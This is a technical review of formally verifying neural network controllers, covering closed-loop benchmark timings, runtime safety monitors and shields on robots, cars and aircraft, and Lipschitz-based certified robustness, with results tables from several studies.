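All of these instances concern a network by itself. A closed-loop proof takes longer because the verifier must also follow the machine's motion over many control periods. In the latest round of the annual comparison of closed-loop verifiers, four tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025 (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

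The table gives run times for CORA, a leading verifier from the Technical University of Munich that computes reachable sets. The last column is the period the proof covers divided by the time CORA took.

| Benchmark | Control period | Period covered | Computing time | Seconds covered per second of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.1 s | 5 s | 3.2 s | 1.6 |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | 5 s | 33.4 s | 0.15 |
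| Robot navigation, standard training | 0.2 s | 6 s | 411.6 s | 0.015 |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 0.2 s | 6 s | 2.3 s | 2.6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.02 s | 10 s | 227.2 s | 0.04 |

In the cruise-control benchmark, CORA computes five seconds of driving in 3.2 seconds, which is faster than real time. That is still too slow for an online monitor that runs one check at a time, because the 2e + h rule requires each check to cover more than twice its running time. Of the five cases in the table, only the navigation robot with set-based training meets this condition. If the robot started a check every 2.3 seconds, a six-second horizon would leave about 1.4 seconds of warning.

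The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Set-based training, which adjusts a network's parameters using whole sets of possible states instead of single ones, made the proof about 180 times faster. For the ordinary controller, CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly before it could prove anything.

CORA succeeded on the pole benchmark only after its developers reduced the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, the reachable set grew so large that CORA reached no conclusion after 95 seconds, although the simulated flights looked stable.

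As in 2025, none of the 12 benchmarks includes a camera or a laser scanner. The largest models, of an aircraft and a quadrotor, have 12 state variables each.

In a 2020 case study, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania trained a dozen networks to steer a small racing car directly from the readings of a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser rays. The verifiers of the time could handle about 40 rays, whereas a typical scan has 1,081, spaced a quarter of a degree apart over 270 degrees. With only 40 rays over the same arc, neighbouring rays are almost 7 degrees apart. At a distance of 5 metres, that leaves gaps of about 60 centimetres, so the scanner could miss a narrow post.

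Ivanov and colleagues also drove the real car and compared its behaviour with the proofs. In surroundings similar to their model, the networks that did well in verification also tended to drive safely. Real scans also contained faults, which a proof that assumes correct distances doesn't cover. The comparison is valuable because it tests the model behind the proof, but the verification was done offline, with no deadline.

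Since then, input size has become less of an obstacle for networks on their own, as the VGG16 proofs show. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends another established verifier to video, to networks that process graphs and to small errors in a network's parameters. For networks too large to verify exactly, the tool can run the network on sampled inputs and derive a probabilistic guarantee, which is weaker than a proof because it relies on samples. The time this method takes grows with the time needed to run the network, so it should be easier to predict.

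### Why a high control frequency makes proofs harder

A controller usually performs better if it updates its commands more often. But more frequent updates can make proofs harder, as ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* with a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing films the runway, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a simple formula converts these into a steering angle.

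The study built on earlier work that had made the problem manageable. That work shrank the camera images from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones and used a generator to produce the image for each position and heading, with two further variables for changes in the surroundings. The verifier therefore had to check a single network with four inputs.

A grid of 128 by 128 cells (16,384 in total) covers the possible positions and headings. For each cell, the tool computes which cells the aircraft could reach one control period later. It then works backwards from the edge of the runway and marks every cell from which the aircraft might eventually leave the runway. An aircraft that starts in any of the remaining cells will stay on the runway indefinitely, which a proof over five or ten seconds cannot establish.

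| Control frequency | Share of the state space with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |

The loss at 100 hertz comes from rounding in the proof, not from the aircraft becoming more dangerous. Suppose a cell is 16 centimetres wide and the aircraft drifts sideways at half a metre per second. With a one-second period, the aircraft moves 50 centimetres per step, and the tool rounds its new range of positions outwards to whole cells, which adds at most 16 centimetres on each side. At 100 hertz, the aircraft moves only half a centimetre per step, but that is enough to touch the next cell, so the tool has to include all of that cell in the range. After 100 steps, the range has spread by 100 cells, or 16 metres, although the aircraft has moved only 50 centimetres.

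Smaller cells would reduce the error. But if the cells shrink in proportion to the distance travelled per period, a tenfold increase in frequency would require 100 times as many, even with only two state variables.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided the repeated rounding by treating the controller as if it acted continuously. In each cell, they replaced the network with a linear formula plus a margin of error. An existing tool can then follow the aircraft's motion over a longer step without stopping at every command. This gave a guarantee for 84% of the state space, more than the older method achieved at 10 or 100 hertz.

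The guarantee depends on the network staying within the margin in every cell. The researchers estimated the margins from sampled runs of the network, then tried to verify them with α,β-CROWN and nnenum. For about 80% of the cells, the tools neither proved the margin nor found a counterexample. Most α,β-CROWN runs did not finish even with a 12-hour timeout, and nnenum mostly stopped with errors. In the other cells, the tools proved most of the margins and refuted a few, which the network exceeded by around 5%. Widening all the margins by 10% reduced the safe share only slightly, to 83%, but that figure was still not fully proved because most of the margins remained unverified.

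The continuous model is also an idealisation, because a real controller acts at intervals. The researchers note that these intervals fluctuate slightly. A controller with a nominal rate of 20 hertz might wait 48 milliseconds before one command and 53 before the next. Neither the fixed-frequency proof nor the continuous one covers this case, which the researchers leave to future work.

The checks that the tools could not complete in 2024 have since become much easier to solve. Bak and ArjomandBigdeli submitted 60 of them to VNN-COMP as a benchmark called LinearizeNN. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60, with an average timeout of 15 minutes. The nine include α,β-CROWN and nnenum, as well as SobolBox, which estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation and is not sound. The benchmark covers only a small part of the original grid. If all 16,384 cells needed the full 15 minutes, a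 single computer would take about 170 days. Many computers could share that work before an aircraft enters service, but none of the checks could be left until the aircraft was on the runway.

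## Trials that checked a neural network controller while it was running

The tools in the annual comparisons have minutes to finish, and no moving machine depends on their results. A few research groups have put checks inside the control loop, where each check has to finish within a fraction of a second. They mostly met their deadlines by checking something simpler than the neural network, such as the path a car would take under the network's latest command.

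### Where the method came from

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) addresses a weakness in the simplex architecture. The monitor must determine whether the backup controller can still recover from the current state. Engineers used to compute the set of recoverable states before deployment, but their methods left out many of them, so a monitor that relies on such a set alone switches to the backup too early.

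Bak and colleagues kept a precomputed set and added a short calculation during operation. If a proposed command would take the machine outside the set, the monitor computes where the backup could take it from there, and allows the command if every possible path returns to the set without passing through an unsafe state. On an inverted pendulum, this made the usable region 227% larger.

The calculation produces a rough answer first and refines it for as long as it is allowed to run. A hard real-time system also needs a bound on the worst-case execution time. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, showed that a single precision setting can limit the number of rounds in the calculation, so such a bound can be derived. Their smallest bound on an Infineon XMC4500, a small processor for industrial control, was 32.861 milliseconds, which would leave about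 17 milliseconds free in a 50-millisecond control period. The paper is a two-page report on work in progress, but its time limit is proved, whereas the trials with neural networks report only measured times.

### A racing car with 25 milliseconds for each check

Musau and colleagues adapted the method to the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a Jetson TX2 embedded computer. One of the controllers they tested was DAVE-2, a vision network that other researchers had designed to steer a full-size car from camera images. Musau and colleagues trained it to imitate a controller that follows the middle of the track. The network controlled only the steering, and the car had a fixed target speed of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres per second.

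The controller issues 20 commands per second, and the monitor has 25 milliseconds to check each one. The monitor calculates where the car could go over the next 1.0 seconds if the command stayed the same. In the first pass, it divides that second into ten steps and computes a box for each step that contains every position the car could be in. It then tests whether any box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted positions, which are calculated as if that car kept its speed and direction.

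If there is time left, the monitor halves the step length and repeats the calculation with 20 boxes, then 40, and so on. Shorter steps give tighter boxes and so fewer false alarms. Each pass takes about twice as long as the one before, so the monitor starts another only if it estimates there is time to finish. Every completed pass covers all the positions that the model allows, so stopping early is still sound.

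This monitor, like the one in the wall example, checks the network's commands and not the network itself. It tests whether the car would crash if it held the present steering command for one second. The real network would issue 20 different commands in that time, so a positive verdict doesn't predict what the car will do.

Musau and colleagues chose one second because the car could stop in about that time from the speeds they used. If the car brakes with its wheels at the same angle, it should stay on the arc that the monitor has just checked and miss the walls. The actual backup instead steers towards open gaps at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops if an obstacle comes within half a metre. The researchers assumed that this backup was safe and didn't verify it.

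The simulations tested three controllers at three speeds, with two levels of traffic, and with and without obstacles. Each combination had five one-minute runs. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of runs.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, monitor and backup |
|---|---|---|
| Vision network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
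| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor helped the vision network a great deal but did not make it safe. It also seems to have made the gap follower worse, although the paper reports fewer collisions for that controller too. With the monitor running, all ten of the gap follower's collisions occurred at 0.5 metres per second in the lighter traffic, where it had never crashed without the monitor. The monitor accepted only about 17% of the gap follower's commands in those runs, so the backup probably drove most of the time. The other cars were travelling at 0.5 metres per second, and a car limited to 0.3 may have been in their way.

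Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions in later experiments by looking much further ahead, but the backup then took over far more often. The backup also takes over more often when the monitor allows for errors in its model of the car. With exact knowledge of the car's position and no allowance for model error, the vision network was in control 80% of the time. This fell to 63% when the model's constants could be wrong by 20%, and to 37% when they could be wrong by 40%. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the network was in control 18% of the time with the 40% allowance.

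The researchers measured timing in 30 one-minute runs for each row of the next table. A missed deadline is a check that took longer than its allotted 25 milliseconds.

| Computer | Car's speed | Mean time | Longest time in a run, averaged over runs | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, simulated car | 0.5 m/s | 15.4 ms | 28.5 ms | 2.62% |
| Laptop, simulated car | 1.0 m/s | 14.9 ms | 28.4 ms | 2.83% |
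| Jetson TX2, real car | 0.5 m/s | 10.4 ms | 24.4 ms | 0.00% |
| Jetson TX2, real car | 1.0 m/s | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

At 20 checks per second, 2.83% is about 34 missed deadlines a minute, and 0.03% is about one every three minutes. The 31.6 milliseconds in the last row has a standard deviation of 17.8 milliseconds across the runs, so the slowest checks probably approached or exceeded the 50-millisecond control period. The computers ran ordinary Linux, which cannot guarantee when a program gets processor time.

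Much of the Jetson's apparent speed advantage over the laptop comes from the track. The real track was about 2 metres wide at its widest, so the boxes often touched a wall, and the program ends a pass as soon as it finds a collision. This monitor therefore tends to finish a pass sooner when the car is in danger.

Musau and colleagues did not calculate how much warning their monitor gives, but the 2e + h rule for monitors gives an estimate. With a check every 0.05 seconds (e) and a horizon of 1.0 seconds, the warning time (h) is 0.9 seconds. A car moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.35 metres in that time, and to stop within it would have to brake at about 1.7 metres per second squared. This estimate is optimistic because the rule assumes that the check covers everything the machine might do, and this check covers only one fixed command.

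### Predicting the network's later commands

To predict what a machine will do, a monitor has to work out the commands the network will issue later. Yang and colleagues tried this with a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second. Its controller, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, receives the robot's position and heading and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The researchers trained the network to make a left turn in an empty space, then added obstacles it could not detect.

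Their reachability tool, POLAR-Express, describes a set of states with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. It passes the Taylor model through the network layer by layer, approximating each ReLU by another polynomial, to find all the commands the network could give. It then moves the robot's equations forward by one step and repeats the process. If the resulting set overlaps an obstacle, a backup controller steers the robot around it until the network's path is clear again.

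The monitor ran every 0.2 seconds on a laptop. With a lookahead of 10 steps, the check took less than 0.2 seconds on average when the Taylor model's degree was 3 or lower. The degree of the polynomials that replaced the ReLUs made little difference. With 15 steps, the average check took 0.26 seconds, which is too long. These are averages over 10 trips, so individual checks may have taken longer.

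Increasing the lookahead from 10 to 30 steps also raised the share of time the robot spent under the backup controller, from 27% to 32%. The published shares imply that the whole trip took about 89 seconds with 30 steps, compared with 78 seconds with 10.

This trial ran a neural network verifier inside a control loop, but on an easy problem. The check started from the robot's estimated position, and Yang and colleagues left uncertainty about the system to future work. If the starting point is exact and nothing disturbs the robot, there is only one path to predict, and an ordinary simulation would find nearly the same path with much less computation. Computing reachable sets becomes worthwhile when the position could be wrong by, say, 10 centimetres, but the sets are then larger and false alarms are more likely.

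The researchers also assumed that the backup was safe, though they note that it could leave the robot in a state from which the network cannot recover. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses an earlier version of the same tool, POLAR, but only after training, not while the robot drives. The study used small networks because larger ones take more computation to verify.

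### Checking a certificate instead of the controller

The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* also analyses a neural network. It verifies a neural certificate, a network separate from the controller that scores the safety of each state, and it needs only the limits on the controller's commands. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu simulated a satellite whose controller issued a new command every 0.1 seconds. They tested four certificates of different sizes on 323 flights with random starting states.

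They also gave each certificate to an offline verifier, which tried to prove it correct for every state. The table compares the results.

| Hidden layers and neurons per layer | Offline verifier | Flights with a violation, 4-second lookahead | Flights with a violation, 20-second lookahead | Mean time per check, 20-second lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | Proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 | 4.1 ms |
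| 4 layers of 8 | Proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 | 8.2 ms |
| 8 layers of 16 | No answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 | 4.0 ms without a violation, 7.8 ms with one |
| 16 layers of 16 | Refuted in 6 s | 5 | 181 | 4.4 ms without a violation, 8.9 ms with one |

A violation means that the certificate fails to meet its own conditions somewhere the satellite could go. The satellite is not necessarily about to crash. The third row is the best evidence for online verification in any of these trials. The offline verifier could not determine in two hours whether the certificate was correct, while the monitor found errors during the flights using checks that took a few milliseconds each.

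The average times are all far below the 0.1-second control interval, but the checks took about twice as long on flights with a violation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu also don't name the computer they used, and a spacecraft's processor is likely to be much slower than a laptop's.

### Doing without a trusted backup

The car and the Turtlebot both relied on backups that nobody had verified. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to trust the backup. Their system works with complete plans instead of single commands:

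1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan that should end in a permanently safe state, such as a car standing at the roadside.
3. The monitor checks the whole plan against a model of the machine.
4. If the plan passes in time, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out its first command.
5. If the plan fails or the check is late, the machine continues with the plan stored earlier.

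The safety proof is short. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces each plan only with another safe one, so there is always a safe plan to follow. A missed deadline makes the machine less efficient but not less safe. The proof holds even if both controllers are faulty, provided that the monitor and the model are correct.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft. The backup controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system. The aircraft started on a circle and flew towards the opposite side. With the networks alone, two of three aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, which had to keep them 1,500 feet apart, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The monitor let the aircraft come as close as 1,600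 feet, so it interfered less with their planned routes.

The largest test had 15 aircraft and also kept them just over 1,500 feet apart, but it probably would not have run in real time on the researchers' laptop. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight between commands, but crossing the circle takes about 112 seconds. Fifteen processors working in parallel could cover about 110 seconds.

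Because this flight model contains no uncertainty, a simulation is enough to check a plan. For a group of seven robots with uncertain positions or disturbances, the monitor computed reachable sets. This took at most about 2 milliseconds on the laptop, and the robots needed a new command only every 300 milliseconds. But the robots' equations of motion are linear, which makes reachable sets much easier to compute than for an aircraft.

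### Physical robots in 2026

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) comes closest to running a modern neural network verifier on a physical robot under time pressure. A Kuka robot arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target. The researchers trained a network to predict how the block moves when pushed. The planner tries many sequences of pushes and uses CROWN's linear bounds to compute where the block could end up if its assumed starting position is slightly wrong.

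On an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card, the planner updated its plan about 10 times per second, or about five times with an extra refinement step that adjusts the best plan to shrink its reachable set. In separate measurements of such refinements, a basic calculation took 2.1 milliseconds. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the volume of the reachable set by 70% and took 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty rounds of adjustment reduced it by 80% but took 108 milliseconds, which is longer than the 100-millisecond planning cycle at 10 updates per second.

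The planner adds a penalty to the score of any plan that might be unsafe, but it can still choose that plan if the alternatives score worse. The bounds apply to the network's prediction of the block's motion, which may differ from the real motion. Shen and Chou describe the hardware test as qualitative and give no success rate for it. In simulation, their planner succeeded more often than one without reachable sets when disturbances were large, and about as often when they were small.

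Jäger and colleagues tested a monitor on a wheeled robot driven by a neural network that had learned from a person's demonstrations. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path and received a new command every 50 milliseconds. The monitor predicts where the robot will be and uses results prepared offline to look up whether a backup can recover from there. Over 81,749 decisions, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

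The monitor easily met its deadline, but its model of the robot was inaccurate. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of the path. On the real robot, with deliberate steering faults, the robot strayed by as much as 11.4 metres with the same setting. The researchers found by experiment, not by proof, that they had to predict 15 periods ahead, or 0.75 seconds, to keep every deviation below 0.69 metres. When the network drove the robot on an urban test track, with the monitor predicting 12 periods ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in all three runs.

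### What a positive verdict guarantees

These monitors all use the language of proof, but they prove quite different statements.

| Trial | Network that the check analyses | What the check establishes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musau and colleagues | None | The car hits nothing for one second if its command stays the same | The backup is safe and other cars hold their course |
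| Yang and colleagues | The controller | The robot hits no known obstacle within the lookahead | The estimated position is exact and the backup is safe |
| *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* | The certificate | The certificate's conditions hold wherever the satellite could soon be | The check finishes in time and a fail-safe can take over |
| Mehmood and colleagues | None | The stored plan remains safe indefinitely | The model includes every possible disturbance |
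| Shen and Chou | The model of the block's motion | The predicted position of the block lies within certain limits | The network predicts the real motion correctly |
| Jäger and colleagues | None | A backup can recover from the predicted state | The robot moves as the equations predict |

Mehmood and colleagues have the strongest theoretical guarantee because it holds even with faulty controllers and late checks. But they tested it only in simulation, where the model can match the simulated machine exactly. The wheeled robot's errors show how much a test that assumes this match can miss.

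None of the six trials proves local robustness for a controller that reads sensor data directly. Most of the monitors take the positions of the machine and obstacles as inputs, sometimes with a margin for error. If a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor doesn't receive the pedestrian's position and can approve a command that leads to a collision.

### Networks that interpret camera images

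No published trial seems to have used a verifier to check a perception network on every new frame while a vehicle or robot was moving. Such a trial could easily be missed, since it might have appeared at a conference on robotics, computer vision, real-time systems or verification. The vision network on the F1/10 car ran in a closed loop, but the monitor checked only its commands.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) comes fairly close to the speed needed to check a controller while it runs. It used recorded dashcam footage to check whether small changes to an image could make a driving network break common-sense rules that it had followed on the original image. Each sample took about 0.09 seconds, or almost three frames at 30 frames per second. The time was practically the same for all five perturbation sizes, as expected with bound propagation,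 but the share of samples with a proof fell from 97% to zero as the perturbations grew. A car could perhaps run this check on every third frame, but it would still need a safe response whenever the proof failed.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reduces the size of the problem by describing images with about one variable for every 600 original inputs. Verifying the controller directly on the pixels took almost ten times as long. This work verifies the controller offline, and its proofs cover only images that the smaller set of variables can describe.

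*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) states that its analysis cannot run while the system is operating. The researchers used the offline results to train a second network that evaluates each new image and switches to a backup if it predicts a failure. This network can run online, but its predictions can be wrong, and no proof covers images it was not trained on.

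A statistical bound on the perception network's errors can replace a proof about the network. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) says that applying reachability analysis directly to neural perception is infeasible because models of perception are imperfect or too complex to analyse. It uses conformal prediction, which measures a network's errors on example data and derives a bound that new errors will stay within with a chosen probability. A reachability tool can then treat this bound as uncertainty about the machine's position.

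The paper sets different limits for different states of the machine, because a single limit would have to be large enough for the worst situation, and the resulting uncertainty would build up over time. For example, a network that estimates a car's distance to a wall might be accurate to 10 centimetres nearby but only to 2 metres from far away. With separate limits, the car would not have to allow for the larger error when it is close to the wall. These limits are reliable only if the example data resemble the conditions on the road. Data collected on dry days, for instance, would not support a limit for heavy rain.

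## Doing the expensive part of the proof before deployment

The monitor on the wheeled robot that Jäger and colleagues tested was fast because it looked up results prepared offline. Other researchers have applied the same idea to the neural network itself. They spend minutes or hours on proofs before deployment and leave only a small calculation for each control period or camera frame.

### Proved regions and a shield for the rest

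A controller can be safe over most of its input space and still have pockets of unsafe behaviour that tests miss. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks on a simple two-dimensional navigation task and picked the five best. None of the five hit anything in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs for each that could lead to a collision with a wall.

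A common protection is a shield, a program that checks every action the network proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Unlike the monitor in a simplex architecture, it corrects individual actions. On this task, the shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions, but running it at every step increased the computing time by a factor of 31 to 40.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues reduced this cost by finding out in advance where the network needs no shield:

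1. A sampling program called ε-ProVe splits the input space into boxes and tests random points in each. It keeps splitting until a box appears safe or it gives up and marks the box unsafe.
2. The verifier Marabou tries to prove each box that appears safe. A box with a counterexample joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 of them on average, into fewer and larger ones.
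4. While the agent moves, a lookup determines whether the current input lies in an unsafe box. The shield runs only if it does.

Merging puts some safe inputs in the unsafe boxes, which causes unnecessary checks but no unsafe actions. The proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors. The table shows the effect on computing time, compared with running the network alone.

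| Task | Steps on which the selective shield ran | Computing time, full shield | Computing time, selective shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional navigation | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Robot navigation without a map | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

For the second task, the researchers skipped the Marabou step to save time, so the boxes labeled "safe" in that task have only statistical support. They gave each shield 1,000 logical formulas to check, and a shield with fewer formulas would add less time.

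These figures are averages, and the worst case does not improve. In an unsafe box, the computer does the lookup and then runs the whole shield, so an engineer must reserve at least as much time as for a shield that always runs. If one pass through the network took 1 millisecond, a shield that multiplied the computing time by 40 would use about 40 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control period. The selective version would often free the processor for other work, but it would not allow a shorter control period.

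### Separating a small module from a large model

Large pretrained models can follow spoken or written instructions, but verifying a whole controller built on one is not feasible. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the controller in two. A large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a context, a list of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons, the only part that needs a proof, then chooses the action from this context and a few direct sensor readings.

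The indoor robot's sensor readings are 11 distances from a laser scanner, spread over 180 degrees. Under one of the five safety rules, the network must not choose "forward" if the three middle distances are all below 0.2 metres. The verifier has to show that the network obeys the rule whatever context the large model sends.

| Simulated task | Sensor readings | Input space certified | Offline time | Actions the shield replaced | Success without and with the shield |
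|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 2 | 99.4% | 23 s | 0.09% | 100% and 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 11 | 78.9% | 25 min | 0.12% | 73.1% and 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 11 | 91.2% | 45 min | 1.13% | 80.1% and 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 3 | 82.7% | 55 min | 0.74% | 89.6% and 87.2% |

SmolVLA is a ready-made robot control model with about 256 million parameters. No test runs broke a safety rule with the shield, compared with between 0 and 2.7% without it.

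The certified share of the input space is a poor guide to how often the shield will act. The SmolVLA controller had a larger certified share than the custom one, but the shield replaced its actions about nine times as often, and its success rate fell by 12 percentage points. One reason is that volume counts every combination of readings equally. The indoor rules apply only when two or three neighbouring distances are all below 0.2 metres, out of a range of 3 metres, which is true of about 1% of all combinations. A robot in a cluttered room encounters these combinations far more often. Corsi, Kim and Fox prove that the share of time spent in the uncertified region is at most its volume multiplied by a factor for how unevenly the robot visits the input space. For SmolVLA, the uncertified volume is 8.8%, so a factor of just 12 raises the limit above 100% and makes it useless.

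The paper does not report how long the lookup and shield take. For the five indoor rules, checking a proposed action directly needs at most 13 comparisons of a distance with 0.2 metres, so this shield could easily run at every step, and the certified regions would save hardly any time. They are more useful for showing, before deployment, where the shield might interfere with the robot's task. They could save time on robots with continuous commands and many constraints, where finding a safe replacement action can be slow.

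### Errors in the large model's output

Because the proof covers every possible context, it also covers wrong ones. If the large model misreads the instruction or reports an object that is not there, the small network still obeys the rules throughout the certified region. In one trial on a physical robot, the tracking system gave a false position, and the robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles.

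However, the proof does not guarantee that the robot goes to the right place, and it covers only dangers that the safety sensors can measure. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a glass cup that a robot should not put near the edge of a table. The large model would have to recognise that danger, and no proof guarantees that it will.

The proof also assumes the 11 distances are correct. The rays are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 centimetres at a distance of 0.2 metres, wide enough to miss a thin chair leg. On the physical robot, the software averages each distance over the last three to five scans, at about 10 scans per second. With five scans, the average is about 0.2 seconds out of date. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 metres per second, an obstacle would be about 5 centimetres closer than the reading, which is a quarter of the 0.2-metre threshold.

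When obstacles are close on both sides, the five rules together forbid all three of the robot's available actions (turn left, turn right and move forward), so the shield would need another option, such as stopping.

The 2026 study's guarantee is also only statistical, because it relied on ε-ProVe without the Marabou step. In the simulations, the program sampled 3,500 points at a time, aiming for at most 0.5% of the certified space to be wrong, with 99.99% confidence. That 0.5% could be where the robot spends its time. Running a sound verifier on the certified boxes, as in the 2024 method, would catch these errors.

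On the physical robot, the controller with the shield had no collisions in 18 runs and reached its goal in 11. Without the shield, it also reached the goal in 11 runs but collided in 5. This is encouraging, but with only 18 shielded runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence).

### Reading robustness from a single pass

Dividing the input space does not work for camera images. Halving the range of each of 11 distances gives 2,048 boxes, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives 2^3,072.

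A different method limits how sensitive the network can be anywhere. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Consider the difference between the winning class's score and a rival's. If every such difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a change of size r can reduce it by at most Lr. So if the smallest difference, called the margin, is m, no change smaller than

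m / L

can make a rival win. This number is the certified radius. Size here usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a version for a network whose list of scores has the constant L. One score can rise while another falls, so their difference can change at a rate of up to √2 L, and the radius is m/(√2 L), where m is the margin. Suppose L is 1 and a network gives 0.62 to "stop sign" and 0.28 to the next class. The margin is then 0.34 and the radius is 0.24. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows a change of 61 levels out of 255 in a single value, but only about 1.1 levels if the change is spread evenly over 3,072 values. Covering every change of up to 2 levels per value would take a radius of 0.43.

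Without a known Lipschitz constant, a large margin does not guarantee that a small change to the input will leave the classification unchanged. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from that image.

Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a limit for the whole network. For an ordinary network, this limit is usually far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which would shrink the radius in the stop sign example to about 0.0002. Designers therefore keep each layer's constant at or below 1, often by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. They also train the network to produce large margins, because otherwise the certified radii are correct but close to zero.

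After training, most of these layers run as fast as ordinary ones. Computing the certificate then takes only a few subtractions and a division after the network's normal pass, so its running time is about as predictable as the network's own. Brau and colleagues argue that complete verifiers cannot meet even soft deadlines on networks of interesting size, and that faster, approximate verifiers are still too slow. The competition results support this for camera networks, but the claim is too sweeping for a controller with 100 neurons, where linear bounds need about a millisecond of arithmetic.

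### What these networks give up

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent accuracy figures. ImageNet, the harder of the two image collections in the table, contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Certified radius | Classified correctly | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
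| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The loss is modest on CIFAR-10 but severe on ImageNet, where ordinary networks have exceeded 80% accuracy for years. The smaller radius, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by only about two-thirds of a level. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and was trained partly on computer-generated images, and the ImageNet networks have 2 billion parameters. A certificate that needs only one pass helps little if that pass takes longer than 33 milliseconds on a car's computer.

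The method also excludes standard transformers. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so their sensitivity has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of older designs.

The constant also has to be computed correctly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found serious faults in a widely known program for this purpose. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then certified the network as correct and robust at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42% of 10,000 test digits. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified digits.

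Power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues used a method that approaches from above. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code, and presented it at CAV, a computer-aided verification conference.

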